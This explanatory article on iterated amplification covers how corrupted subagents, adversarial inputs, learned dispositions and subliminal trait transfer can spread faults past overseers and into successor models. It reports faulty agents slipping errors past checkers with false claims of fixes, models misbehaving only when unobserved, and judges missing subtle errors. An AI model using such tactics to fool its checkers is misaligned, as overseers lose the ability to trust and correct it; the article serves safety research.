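# Corrupted subagents in amplification schemes

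## What is an amplification scheme, and what counts as a corrupted subagent?

Iterated amplification, often called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to do or judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed it in blog posts from 2016 onward. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested it on toy problems at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

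A model can learn to play Go or label photographs from feedback, because a program can score the game and a person can label the photograph. Nobody can score a plan for a city's transit system that way, because a snap judgement may be far off and evidence about how the system fares in the long run arrives about ten years late. Christiano proposes letting the person judge with help. The person splits the question into pieces and gives them to copies of the model being trained, called subagents. The person, the subagents and the messages between them make up a composed system, which should judge better than the person or the model could alone. This system then serves as the overseer, and its judgements are used to train the next model.

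All of this depends on the copies. A corrupted subagent is a copy that works against the purpose of the composed system. The risk is that the overseer will accept its answer and pass it on to the next model.

### The loop

A round of the scheme, in its simplest form, goes like this:

1. There is an agent, a model that can already answer some easy questions. (At the very start it answers at random and the person does all the work.)
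2. A person takes a question that is too hard for the agent, breaks it into subquestions, sends each to a copy of the agent, and writes an answer using what comes back. This is amplification: many calls to a weak agent add up to a slower, more capable system.
3. A new model trains on the answers from step 2 until it can produce them directly, without helpers. This is distillation.
4. Copies of the new model take over as helpers, the person moves on to somewhat harder questions, and the next round begins.

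Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction costs, maintenance costs, and non-financial harms such as disruption and damage to the landscape. Estimating construction costs splits into finding comparable projects, estimating what those cost, and working out how this project differs from them. These questions may be simple enough for a modest model to answer. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much extra waiting time a cheaper design is worth, and the hope is that the model learns to make them from the person along with the skill. The split need not be efficient. As long as the subanswers help at all, the composed system does better than a single copy of the agent,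 so the agent can learn from it.

In principle, the question and its subquestions form a tree, but the whole tree never runs at once. In each round, the person splits the question only one level down, and the copies answer using what they learned in earlier rounds, so depth builds up over the rounds. The finished model may also solve the task quite differently from the tree used to train it. A bad subanswer from an early round therefore leaves no record that anyone could look up later. If it persists, it does so as a learned tendency in the model's weights.

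Step 3 comes in two versions. In the first, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, the new model learns to imitate the composed system. In the second, the composed system gives rewards and the new model learns to earn them. Christiano's agenda mixes the two. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, written by someone else but endorsed by Christiano as a reasonable picture of his views, imitation mostly gets the new agent started, and the bulk of the safety guarantee comes from reinforcement learning under the amplified system's supervision. A model that imitates a corrupted overseer reproduces its bad answers, while a model trained on a corrupted overseer's rewards learns whatever that overseer rewards, which could be something no subagent ever wrote.

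### HCH, the idealised limit

If nothing went wrong, the loop would converge to HCH, which Christiano, under the username paulfchristiano (2018), describes in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that dates from January 2016. The name is a recursive acronym for the post's title. Christiano imagines a person named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build such a machine, but the definition is precise, and Christiano thought it was his best way of specifying a person's "enlightened judgment". *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats what a human could do by delegating to copies of themselves as a bound on what the loop could achieve with that human as overseer.

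Commenters on the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies grows forever and no work gets done. Someone replied that Hugh should answer what he can and split only what is too complicated, so that the pieces shrink until someone can deal with them. Another commenter asked about a finite case in which each person has one day and ten queries, and the tree has ten levels. Christiano guessed that such a tree is roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, provided the copies can pass each other pointers to earlier work. He added that most people are less optimistic. A full tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, so there are many chances for a copy to have a bad day.

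A comment about fixed points bears more directly on corruption. The machine must answer as Hugh-with-the-machine would, and more than one pattern of answers can meet that condition. Suppose there is a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy of Hugh could then receive and repeat it, which would satisfy the definition at every level. Christiano conceded that when the chain of questions never ends, HCH has a whole class of solutions, and if a bad one exists, someone has to rule it out. Using perfect copies of one well-meaning person therefore doesn't exclude an answer that spreads by corrupting its readers.

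### The inductive hope

The argument for trusting the overseer is an induction. The first agent is trustworthy because it is weak enough for a person to see whether it is doing anything dangerous. If each copy of an agent is trustworthy, so is the system that a person composes from those copies. If the composed system is trustworthy, so is the model it trains. Each overseer is therefore trustworthy because the agents inside it are, however many times the loop runs.

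Christiano does not claim to have established these steps. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* lists as an open question how to make an agent more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour on the way. It also changes the property that the induction is supposed to preserve to corrigibility, which means being honest, cooperating with overseers and being willing to be corrected by them. Agents need this property because a hundred layers of well-meaning delegation could badly distort what the user wanted. A corrigible agent asks when it is unsure what its overseer would approve of, and Christiano's intuition is that somewhat corrigible agents will want to become more so. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that this requires the humans to have a notion of corrigibility to begin with, and amplification to preserve it. *Universality and security amplification* lists the claim that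 a group of corrigible individuals behaves corrigibly among those that still need an argument.

The distillation step should produce a model that is stronger than the agent it replaces but much weaker than the composed system that trained it. Because the composed system is so much stronger, it can audit the new model. It audits thoroughly but rarely, because each audit takes a lot of resources, and it severely penalizes any subversion it finds.

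The induction depends on every copy being trustworthy, so one corrupted subagent is enough to invalidate it. The overseer may still be sound, since a careful person might notice that one cost estimate is absurd and ask again. But its soundness no longer follows from the soundness of its parts, so we would need a different argument to show it.

### Three sources of corruption

A copy counts as corrupted when it has stopped serving the composed system's purpose, whether or not anything like an intention lies behind that. The cause can be chance, an input, or training. A copy that still works toward that purpose but overestimates ridership is weak rather than corrupted, and later rounds of training may fix it.

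*Chance failure.* Suppose the copy that looks for comparable transit projects usually does this well but, because language models sample their outputs with some randomness, produces something harmful once in a thousand runs. In the usual model, a copy cooperates with probability 1 − ε and acts as an adversary would with a small probability ε. Treating the bad case as adversarial is deliberately pessimistic, because it covers the worst thing a failing copy could do. The natural defence is to run several copies. If their failures are independent, they will seldom fail together, and the sound copies have a chance of outvoting the bad one. Christiano calls this reliability amplification, and it matters because a tree with many nodes has many opportunities for failure.

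*Failure triggered by an input.* Suppose one of the planning documents contains a passage that makes any copy that reads it call the design cheap. Asking three copies then produces three bad answers. Such an input is an attack, even if nobody designed it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of a "weirdly compelling argument" that makes a group of otherwise aligned agents "go insane". OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the task of defending a network of servers and routers, where one of the smallest subtasks is to decide whether a line in a log file is suspicious. Intruders can often influence what is written in the log, so they could deliberately attack the subagent that is supposed to catch them. Security amplification defends against such failures by making harmful inputs harder to construct. Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution,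 shows each agent only a small part of the input and of the reasoning.

A subagent can be corrupted during training. Distillation may give a model a disposition its overseer never meant to teach, such as preferring answers that please the overseer over true ones. Every copy runs on the same weights and has the same disposition, so adding copies doesn't help. Cleaning the input doesn't help either, because the fault is already in the agent. The remaining options are to look for the disposition or train it away. The *Overview of 11 proposals* describes a version in which the composed system checks the model in training whenever the training target changes. Christiano's agenda adds red teams that construct situations in which subversion would be advantageous, and it trains the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. This last idea leads to informed oversight,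 in which the evaluator knows what the evaluated model knows about its own output. It is also the least developed part of the agenda. According to the FAQ, nothing guarantees that the explanations match the agent's actual reasoning, and producing comprehensible descriptions of that reasoning is a major open problem.

The three kinds of failure can look alike to an overseer. One bad answer in a thousand might come from chance, from a rare phrase that appears in that proportion of documents, or from a model that misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught. If the overseer runs the same question again on fresh copies, a chance failure will mostly disappear, while one that a phrase reliably triggers will come back. This test does not distinguish a triggered failure from a learned one, since training may have created the trigger.

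### The 2018 experiments

The 2018 paper is the main early experiment with the loop, and corruption was outside its scope. Christiano and colleagues trained a Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, on five algorithmic tasks:

- applying a permutation of up to 64 elements many times over;
- evaluating a variable defined by a chain of assignments;
- summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards;
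- finding the shortest path between two points in a directed graph;
- finding the label attached to the part of a graph that contains a given point.

A hard-coded algorithm did the splitting, and no human took part. A second model learned to predict the algorithm's decisions so that the experimenters could call the algorithm less often.

The permutation task is a small example of how this works. To find where an element lands after 12 applications, the algorithm queries one copy of the model for where it lands after 6, then queries again for where that result lands after 6 more. Once the model has trained on such answers, it can give the 12-step result directly, and two 12-step calls then yield 24. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It also needed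 much less expert input, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, depending on the task, compared with tens of millions of labelled examples for supervised learning.

The weak experts of the title were not adversarial, but early in training the copies returned noise. The algorithm had some protection against this. It could look up basic facts about the problem, with guaranteed correct answers, and it could return a question mark when subanswers did not fit together. In the shortest-path task, it asked a copy for the first point on the route and then checked that this point was next to the start. This check catches a random answer but would miss a corrupted copy that named a real neighbour on a long detour and then understated the distance from there.

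Christiano and colleagues count the absence of such behaviour among the method's advantages. They argue that coordinating copies of a model should be easier than coordinating people, because the copies train only to solve the problem in front of them, so nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This is surely right for a small network that permutes 64 elements. But applying the argument to a capable model assumes that training for a task leaves the model with no other aim, and learned failure puts that assumption in doubt. OpenAI described the work as being in its very early stages and the domains as toys.

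### Systems that share the structure

Language models have since made the amplification half of the loop easy to assemble. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of a medical literature review in which one model identifies the relevant studies, another extracts and summarises the findings, and a team of experts reviews the summaries. A lead agent that divides a job among subagents and merges their reports works in a similar way. In Christiano's proposal, a person, or a model that predicts that person's decisions, chooses the subquestions and weighs the answers. Here the lead agent does both, so it can be corrupted just as its subagents can. Such a system need not include any distillation, and if no model trains on the merged report, a bad subanswer damages only that report.

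Models that grade other models can provide the distillation half of an amplification scheme, because their scores can be used to train the models they grade. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or verify a main model, and that these proposals fail if the main model learns to exploit its helpers. It rates this risk as high for training against a learned reward model and for several schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. It rates the risk as low to medium for plain imitation of human examples, mainly because an imitator has little incentive to exploit anything. For imitative amplification, it rates the main model's ability to exploit its helpers as high.

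The current plan most similar to the full loop is to have AI agents do alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers agents whose final output is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The paper argues that this assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if none of the agents sabotages the work. Christiano's loop was supposed to keep the composed system much more capable than the model it audits, but this plan sets no limit on how much more capable the successor can be than the agents assessing it. If the successor will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover that research too, because it will be used to assess the following generation.

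## How does one corrupted answer spread through the tree and into the next model?

Christiano worries that a system composed of many agents will be less reliable than one agent. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time, a composed system relies on ten such decisions, and any bad one spoils the result. The composed system may be far more capable than one agent, but it fails about 10% of the time (9.6% if the failures are independent), roughly ten times as often as one agent.

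If the next model learns to reproduce this system, faults included, its copies will fail 9.6% of the time. A system composed of those copies will fail 63% of the time, and the one after that will almost always fail. Starting with a more reliable agent only delays this. If the first agent fails once in a million decisions, the failure rate reaches 63% after six rounds.

Assuming that one bad decision spoils everything is harsh for ordinary mistakes, since a person can often live with one poor cost estimate out of ten. It is more reasonable for corruption, where the failing agent counts as an adversary. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a bad answer and that training passes the fault on in full to the next model. How fast corruption spreads depends mostly on how wrong these last two assumptions are.

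### A tree in which parents check

If a question splits into ten subquestions and each of those splits into ten more, the tree has 111 agents, with one at the top, ten below it and a hundred at the bottom. In this example, each agent produces a bad answer with probability e. The agent that receives a bad answer from below catches it with probability c and replaces it with a sound one. Otherwise, the bad answer goes into that agent's own work and moves up again.

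A fault in the top agent's own work faces no check. A fault one level down gets through with probability 1 − c, and a fault at the bottom has to pass two checks, which happens with probability (1 − c)². The expected number of bad contributions in the final answer is therefore

e × [1 + 10(1 − c) + 100(1 − c)²].

If parents catch half of the bad answers, each question gets an average of 31e bad contributions. If they catch nine in ten, the average is 3e. When e is 1%, these averages are 0.31 and 0.03, compared with 1.11 if nobody checks anything.

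These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real system. They are based on the assumptions that c is the same everywhere, that each check is independent of the others, and that parents never reject a sound answer. The total is a count of contributions, so it can exceed 1. The chance that at least one bad contribution gets through is at most this total.

Each extra level multiplies the newest term by 10(1 − c). Corruption therefore keeps growing with depth unless 10(1 − c) is below 1, which requires parents to catch more than nine bad answers in ten. In the small tree this hardly matters, but in the ten-level HCH tree it matters enormously:

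| Chance c that a parent catches a bad answer | Bad contributions, 111 agents | Bad contributions, 1.1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111e | 1.1 billion × e |
| 0.5 | 31e | 2.4 million × e |
| 0.9 | 3e | 10e |
| 0.95 | 1.75e | 2e |

The threshold depends on how many parts each agent splits its question into. An agent that splits a question in two, as in the permutation task of the 2018 experiments, only needs to catch more than half of the bad answers. Narrow trees have to be deeper to reach the same number of questions, but here they still let fewer bad answers through. A tree with two-way splits needs seven levels below the top to reach a hundred questions, and at c = 0.5 it lets through 8e rather than 31e.

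The weakest assumption is probably that the checks are independent. A bad answer that one reader missed may well be of a kind that other readers miss too. If the second check catches nothing that the first one missed, the total at c = 0.9 rises from 3e to 12e. For hard questions, c is also unlikely to be very high. A parent delegates a question because answering it would take too much work, so it usually cannot check the answer by redoing that work.

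Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a related threshold for teams whose members reread each other's messages over many rounds. In their model, an agent that holds a false claim passes it to each reader with probability β per round and drops it with probability δ. A false claim that few agents hold spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ, the spectral radius of the communication network, measures how strongly messages can circulate and build on one another. A pure tree has no loops, so ρ is zero and the criterion does not apply.

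Among the fitted values, the closest counterpart of c is 1 − β, the chance that a reader does not accept the claim. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.63 across four team structures, far below the 0.9 that a ten-way tree needs. The fitted δ was at most 0.025, so agents that had accepted a claim almost never gave it up.

Errors may grow much less when agents make honest mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a one-level version of the calculation, in which n agents working on separate subtasks fail at most n times as often as one agent, and a central hub that detects errors lowers this limit. It cites measured amplification factors of 17.2 without a hub and 4.4 with one. But a failure rate above 6% cannot grow 17-fold without exceeding 100%, so figures of that size need careful reading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a ratio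 of error rates of only about 1.1 to 1.3, which it distinguishes from a second factor that measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures. This ratio comes from teams working normally, so estimating c for a corrupted member requires an experiment that deliberately includes one.

### Teams with a faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each team had two to five agents, and the others did not know that one was faulty. The experimenters either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make stealthy errors while still doing its job, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines.

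The six systems use three structures. In a linear team, work moves one way, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. Members of a flat team talk back and forth. A hierarchical team adds a higher-level agent, such as a judge that listens to two debaters. Average scores across four tasks, out of 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear ones.

This ranking held for both models and both kinds of fault. The exact sizes are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods. The task mattered as well:

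- code generation lost 22.6 points;
- mathematics lost 9.9;
- judging which of two texts is better lost 5.4;
- translation lost 4.7.

One small error can break a program, but a translation with one poor word is still mostly right. An amplification tree that designs a transit system probably includes both kinds of task.

The programming results allow a rough estimate of c. A linear team of three scored 76.2 when all its agents worked properly and 40.9 when errors were inserted into the coder's messages. If every altered message would otherwise have broken the program, the team rescued about 54% of the tasks it could normally solve. Some of the errors were probably harmless, so this figure overstates how many tasks the team rescued. Huang and colleagues then told the agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector who read and corrected every message. The score rose to 73.8, or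 97% of normal. When the faults came from rewritten instructions instead, the two measures together recovered 96.4% of the loss.

By this estimate, fairly simple changes took the team from well below the 0.9 threshold to above it. But programs are unusually easy to check. This team could run its code through an external compiler, and a forecast of transit ridership can't be tested that way. The inserted errors also weren't designed to fool the inspector.

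A small case study in the same paper is closer to what a corrupted subagent might do. A comment claiming that a bug had been fixed got wrong code past the agents in all six systems. Without the comment, the agents in the example found the error. The faulty agent had changed what the others believed about the code, which was more effective than hiding the mistake.

Obvious faults did less damage, and some even helped. When the share of wrong lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In some runs, the agents then fixed an older error along with the inserted one. A corrupted subagent that wants to influence the result therefore has reason to make only a few, plausible errors. Average scores under random errors will understate what such a subagent could do.

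### Which structure protects the answer?

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, reverses the ranking. It covers more than 29,000 executions across 100 tasks in which messages between agents went missing, arrived incomplete or contained corrupted content. Flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

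The difference makes sense given which information the final agent could still reach. In Huang's hierarchical systems, more than one member works on the same subtask, so the top agent can compare several versions of an answer. In the newer experiments, when evidence failed to reach the agent that had to verify or decide, flat teams could often get it another way, while sequential and hierarchical teams could not. Knowing that a system is hierarchical therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it can recover.

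A plain amplification tree has one route for each subquestion. One agent answers, its parent reads the answer, and no other agent in the tree has the correct answer to compare it with. In this respect, the tree resembles the hierarchical teams that did so badly. Having several copies answer the same subquestion and vote would add a second route, provided the copies do not share the fault. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' evidence-recovery mechanism worked as long as one path remained unaffected, but failed when the same fault reached every path.

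Silent failures, in which the task fails without any immediate signal, made up 20.7% of the failures with complete records, and 76.2% of those where a message was missing part of its content. Those messages were still well-formed, so the receiving agents carried on. Switching to a different model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat structure recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. The experiments used damaged messages and no corrupted agents, so they show how much a second route helps against a fault that does not adapt to it.

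Two smaller findings fit this reading. *ResMAS* (2026) finds that teams withstand random agent failures better as they gain members and links. In Christiano's example, adding decisions makes failure more likely because every one of them has to be right. The two are compatible if the extra team members can stand in for one another. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) tested teams with one agent compromised per round. Teams with fixed roles and fixed communication patterns had the largest losses, and the paper's own design, which moves a suspect agent to standby, had the smallest. That result depends on the system being able to tell which agent is suspect.

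### Where the fault enters

In the tree calculation, a fault is more likely to corrupt the final answer the closer it is to the top. At c = 0.5, a bad answer from the bottom has a 25% chance of reaching the final answer, one from the middle has a 50% chance, and a fault at the top is already in it. But the bottom has far more agents and accounts for 25 of the 31 expected contributions, so most of the corruption would come from agents that each have little influence. With better checking, at c = 0.9, all three levels contribute equally.

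The calculation leaves out faults that pass down the tree. An agent in the middle of the tree writes subquestions for ten others. If it asks about the construction cost of the wrong route, ten sound agents will return accurate but useless answers, and nothing in them will look wrong. Huang and colleagues found that teams did worse on programming problems when the fault was in an agent that hands out tasks than when it was in one that carries them out. One team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Another scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. The gaps are only a few points, and this comparison covered only two teams.

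The same thing has happened in recorded failures without deliberate sabotage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the point where each went wrong. In CaptainAgent, where a manager agent assembles a group, 20% of the failed runs went wrong at the start because the manager gave the group the wrong task.

The typical error in this collection travelled five recorded steps before its effects were visible. Often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Fabricated facts tended to surface sooner than misread observations. In Magentic-One, another multi-agent system, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent used. Since the collection contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often agents did catch an error.

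The damage also depends on the stage at which information is lost. In the administrative tasks of Zhou and colleagues, sequential and hierarchical teams still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs when they lost an observation, such as a tool's result, but never succeeded when they lost the evidence on its way to the final verifier or decision-maker.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure these differences instead of assuming one value of c. They run the same task with and without an inserted error and have a separate model score how much each agent's input and output change. For each agent, they fit one matrix that describes how incoming messages make up its input and another that describes how its output responds to that input. They predict the change in the final answer by multiplying the matrices along each path and adding the results. The tree calculation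 does the same with a single number in place of each matrix.

In tests on six workflows and three Qwen models, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicts the final effect directly. This suggests that one could estimate a composed system's weak points by testing its parts, at least for the kinds of errors tested. But an adversarial subagent could choose an error that the other agents respond to differently. The scores also measure how far the final answer moves, not how often it is wrong.

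### What distillation does to a fault

Whatever gets through the tree becomes training material. Let r be the share of the composed system's failure rate that the next model inherits. With ten subquestions per round, the failure rate of the copies then changes by a factor of about 10(1 − c)r from one round to the next, as long as the rates are small. Christiano's arithmetic is the case in which c is 0 and r is 1. If parents catch half of the bad answers, corruption stops growing only if training removes at least four-fifths of what is left. (This is again an illustration. It ignores the person's own mistakes and any new faults that training creates.)

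If 5% of the composed system's answers are bad in the same recognisable way, a model that imitates it faithfully will also be bad 5% of the time. Mixing in sound answers from elsewhere lowers that rate. Faults can also average out. If the overseer usually answers a question correctly and otherwise gives various wrong answers, a model that always returns the answer it finds most likely will return the right one. This only works if the errors are scattered. When the copies always fail on the same kind of question, the wrong answer is the most likely one, and the model learns to give it confidently.

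Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, set out to measure this in the only amplification system published at the time. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan; the name is short for "failures in RL-based amplification". He wanted to find out when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it, and so whether the scheme needs a separate step to restore reliability. Möhn planned to take the code from the 2018 experiments, introduce failures into the overseer and see how they affected the trained model. He would then convert the system from supervised learning to reinforcement learning and repeat the test.

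His first experiments used a very small model and easy tasks so that he could run them quickly on his own computer. In one encouraging result, the trained model became more reliable than the composed system that supervised it, as one would expect if the overseer's faults partly averaged out. He reported that most of the other results either confirmed that he had understood the code or were useless because of mistakes in the set-up.

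The project did not get much further. Christiano funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, after which two grant-makers turned him down. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explains that his results had not been strong enough to persuade Christiano to continue funding him. He published no results for the reinforcement-learning version, the one he most wanted to study. The one favourable result comes from a small model on tasks with a single correct answer, so it is only weak evidence.

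In theory, the effect should be smaller for reinforcement learning. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the overseer fails 1% of the time and then gives the worst possible reward. Christiano points out that this shifts the expected reward for any action by only about 0.01. An action that deserves 0.5 less than the alternative still gets at least 0.485 less on average, so the model should learn to avoid it. By contrast, an imitator trained on the same overseer learns to produce a terrible action 1% of the time if the overseer does.

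This protection depends on the failures being random. If a certain phrase in a plan reliably corrupts the subagents that read it, the overseer fails on all of its judgements of that plan instead of 1% of them, and the reward can be wrong by the full 1. Once the model produces the phrase by chance, reinforcement learning will favour it. The argument also assumes that training finds the best policy. Christiano notes that a real model will keep some small chance of a bad decision, and that the next round of amplification will multiply it.

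### Traits that pass through clean data

In the cases described so far, a fault reaches the next model only if it appears in the training answers or the rewards. But experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, on what they called subliminal learning, suggest that deleting every bad answer before training may not be enough to keep a fault out of the next model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model, the teacher, is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on what is left without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat, and its answers to other questions may also reflect a love of cats. According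 to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), misaligned and unsafe behaviour can pass on in the same way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect on seven further tasks.

A shared starting point seems to be the most important condition for transfer. In the original experiments, transfer required a teacher and student that came from the same base model or behaved very similarly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports no transfer between models with different origins, while *Trait-Direction Drift* finds some, but much less. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. It shows that if teacher and student have the same initial weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. An amplification scheme may well meet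 this condition, since the simplest way to build the next model is to start from the same base as the last one.

The training method also matters, and the evidence here is more reassuring. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. The effect appeared under LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It was strongest when that addition was neither very small nor very large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only under this kind of low-rank training, and proposes that the student learns a single direction in its internal activations that reproduces the teacher's bias.

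I would not conclude from this that full training is safe, because the experiments cover small open models and mostly harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, a trait that passes only under particular training settings is a weaker threat than the first reports suggested.

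The amplification loop has many rounds, so it matters whether such a trait fades. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and followed the preference through ten successive students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on number sequences from its predecessor. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untouched base model never mentioned them in 300 attempts.

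After the first step, each generation kept about nine-tenths of the previous one's rate. If parents in a ten-way tree caught half of the bad answers, a random fault passed on at that rate would grow more than fourfold per round. The comparison is loose, because a learned preference is present in every copy at once and Vo and colleagues tested it without any amplification. They also chose two of their three chains because those teachers' outputs passed the filter at a high rate, so a typical chain might pass on less of the preference. A composed system would also mix text from many subagents with the person's own writing, and nobody has tested whether a hidden trait would still be passed on after that mixing.

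Whether the students mentioned owls depended heavily on the system prompt, a short instruction that precedes every conversation. They had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. Their internal activations were still shifted toward those of the owl-loving teachers on every test prompt. Adding a student's shift to the activations of the untouched base model made that model mention owls in 18.9% of its answers, also without the system prompt. An overseer who tested these students only without the system prompt would have seen no sign of the preference in their answers.

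## Why does checking the composed system not remove the problem?

People can test the composed system's answers before relying on them or training a model on them. These tests catch many faults, but they have four limitations. The checker usually consists of the same agents as the system it checks. An answer can pass every test and also do something nobody wanted. Some faults are too rare to turn up in testing. A judge who sees only the top of the tree cannot tell which of the many steps below went wrong.

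### A checker made of the same agents

Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to forget that new tram lines need bridges. One copy estimates the cost of a transit plan and leaves the bridges out. If two more copies review the estimate, both forget the bridges too, so the second review does no more than the first to catch the omission. Two reviewers would together miss only one error in a hundred if each missed one in ten independently of the other.

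In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged, in a fresh context, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To test whether the models were lenient towards wrong answers in general, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

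In the tree calculation, this would put c, the chance that a parent catches a bad answer, at about 0.29, while a ten-way tree needs a c above 0.9. The 0.29 estimate is probably too low for most subquestions. Checking a claim about a scan takes about as much work as reading the scan, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions.

Having the model solve the question again without seeing its first answer didn't help much. On questions it had got wrong, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. When the verdicts served as feedback over five rounds of correction, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. At most 5.9% ended up correct.

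Go programs show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a flaw that an opponent can exploit. Christiano has used AlphaGo as a model of amplification, because its search calls a neural network many times and plays better than the network does alone. The later program KataGo also combines a network with search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that researchers used less than 14% of KataGo's computing power to train an opponent that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the attack still worked when the search visited up to 10 million positions. Presumably the search inherits the network's flaw because it uses the same network at every position.

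Using a different model as the checker helps only partly. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, about as high between providers as within one. These findings conflict on whether switching developers helps. But 0.21 is far from 1, so an outside checker should catch some errors that a model's own copies would miss. This advantage may shrink, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

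### Errors that the checker never reports

A checker can miss many errors even if it shares no parts with the model it checks. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had an OpenAI model judge solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen models of different sizes, without showing it the correct answers. The judge accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong solutions and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters. The judge was the same throughout, so the difference is probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

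Some results from the same experiments are encouraging for amplification, where the composed system is supposed to be much stronger than the model it audits. With harder problems and stronger judges, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell from 42% to between 5% and 9%. That would be low enough for a ten-way tree, at least on questions the judge can mostly solve itself. But one of these judges rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about one correct solution in seven.

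Rajput and colleagues also trained a model on corrections to the answers that the judge had rejected. The whole system's error rate, as measured by the judge, stayed at about 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These results come from a single training run, but chance variation can't easily explain a gap this large.

Checking the composed system does not remove errors that the judge accepts, because they count as correct answers in the statistics and never become training examples. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and the judge misses half of its errors, training on the other half can look completely successful while the system still gives wrong answers about 10% of the time. Rajput and colleagues derive roughly this kind of floor on the error rate in theory, but they could not observe it because their training made every small model worse. The judge's figures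 did not show that decline either.

An amplification scheme that relies on its own overseer to measure progress has the same problem. Measuring how much the overseer misses requires answers from outside the scheme, for example on questions that a slow but reliable method can answer.

### X and only X

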